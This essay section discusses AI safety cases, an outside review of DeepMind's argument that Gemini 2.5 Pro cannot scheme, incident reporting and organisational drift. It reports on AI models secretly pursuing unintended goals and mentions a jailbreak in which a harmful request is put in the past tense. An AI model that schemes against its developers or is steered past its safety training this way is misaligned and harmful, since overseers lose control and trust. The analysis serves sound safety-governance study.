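Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, believe the safety case method can transfer to frontier AI but that AI researchers have left out much of it. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system retires. Many AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that testing it without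 a crash would not be enough.

In a fuller safety case for a model that might help someone make a weapon, the developer would first explain what dangerous material it removed from the training data and why it could not remove everything. It would then describe how it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and what other safeguards it added. Someone would have to take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

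Others doubt that safety cases suit AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and calls modern AI "the opposite". It proposes new templates to deal with this. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of, so it could create a false sense of safety. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't.

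One published case has had a thorough outside review. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It said a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged both steps of DeepMind's argument. Severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a model with similar access to important systems could do comparable damage without hiding its actions. The reviewers found the tests moderately good evidence that Gemini could not reliably do those particular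 tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also had to supply their own definition of severe harm, because the safety case had none.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and said the gaps in it reflected the state of the field. It was unclear whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. The review is an encouraging test of the method, because six people working about a day a week for three months found serious gaps using mostly public documents. Working full-time, they might have finished in about three weeks. That would fit within OpenAI's recent two-month release cycle, though the developer would need time to reply.

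However, a safety case that depends on what a model can't do won't stay valid for long. Barrett and colleagues note that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind's argument assumes the model lacks, because those abilities make products more useful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) likewise describes auditing a model before release as aiming at "a moving target". Once models have these abilities, developers will have to argue that their safeguards would work despite them, and the CrowdStrike example suggests that ordinary safeguards may not.

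### Learning from small failures

Incident reporting should transfer to AI more easily than safety cases, because investigators can often establish what an AI agent did without being able to explain why. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that recorded AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper argues that these counts are far too low, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and laws require reports only of serious harm. The counts also do not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use. Airlines can divide accidents by flights, but nobody has a comparable total for AI use.

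Aviation also learns from near misses, but *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether they include near misses. Governments could decide whether near misses count without any advance in AI research.

Incident reports are harder to use for frontier AI than for aircraft. Aviation authorities can correct a misleading instruction for every pilot at once, but a correction to a model may be much narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people got around a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A developer that fixes the behaviour described in an incident report may therefore have fixed only the version that was reported.

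Lessons about organisations don't have this problem. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) study the Three Mile Island accident, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the 737 MAX crashes, and argue that AI companies face the same pressures to drift towards failure. They warn that a company can complete every safety process it has and still cause a disaster. Three disasters can't show how often such drift ends harmlessly, so the study is weak evidence that an AI catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence that directors should ask which warnings their staff have grown used to, which they can do without understanding how a model works.
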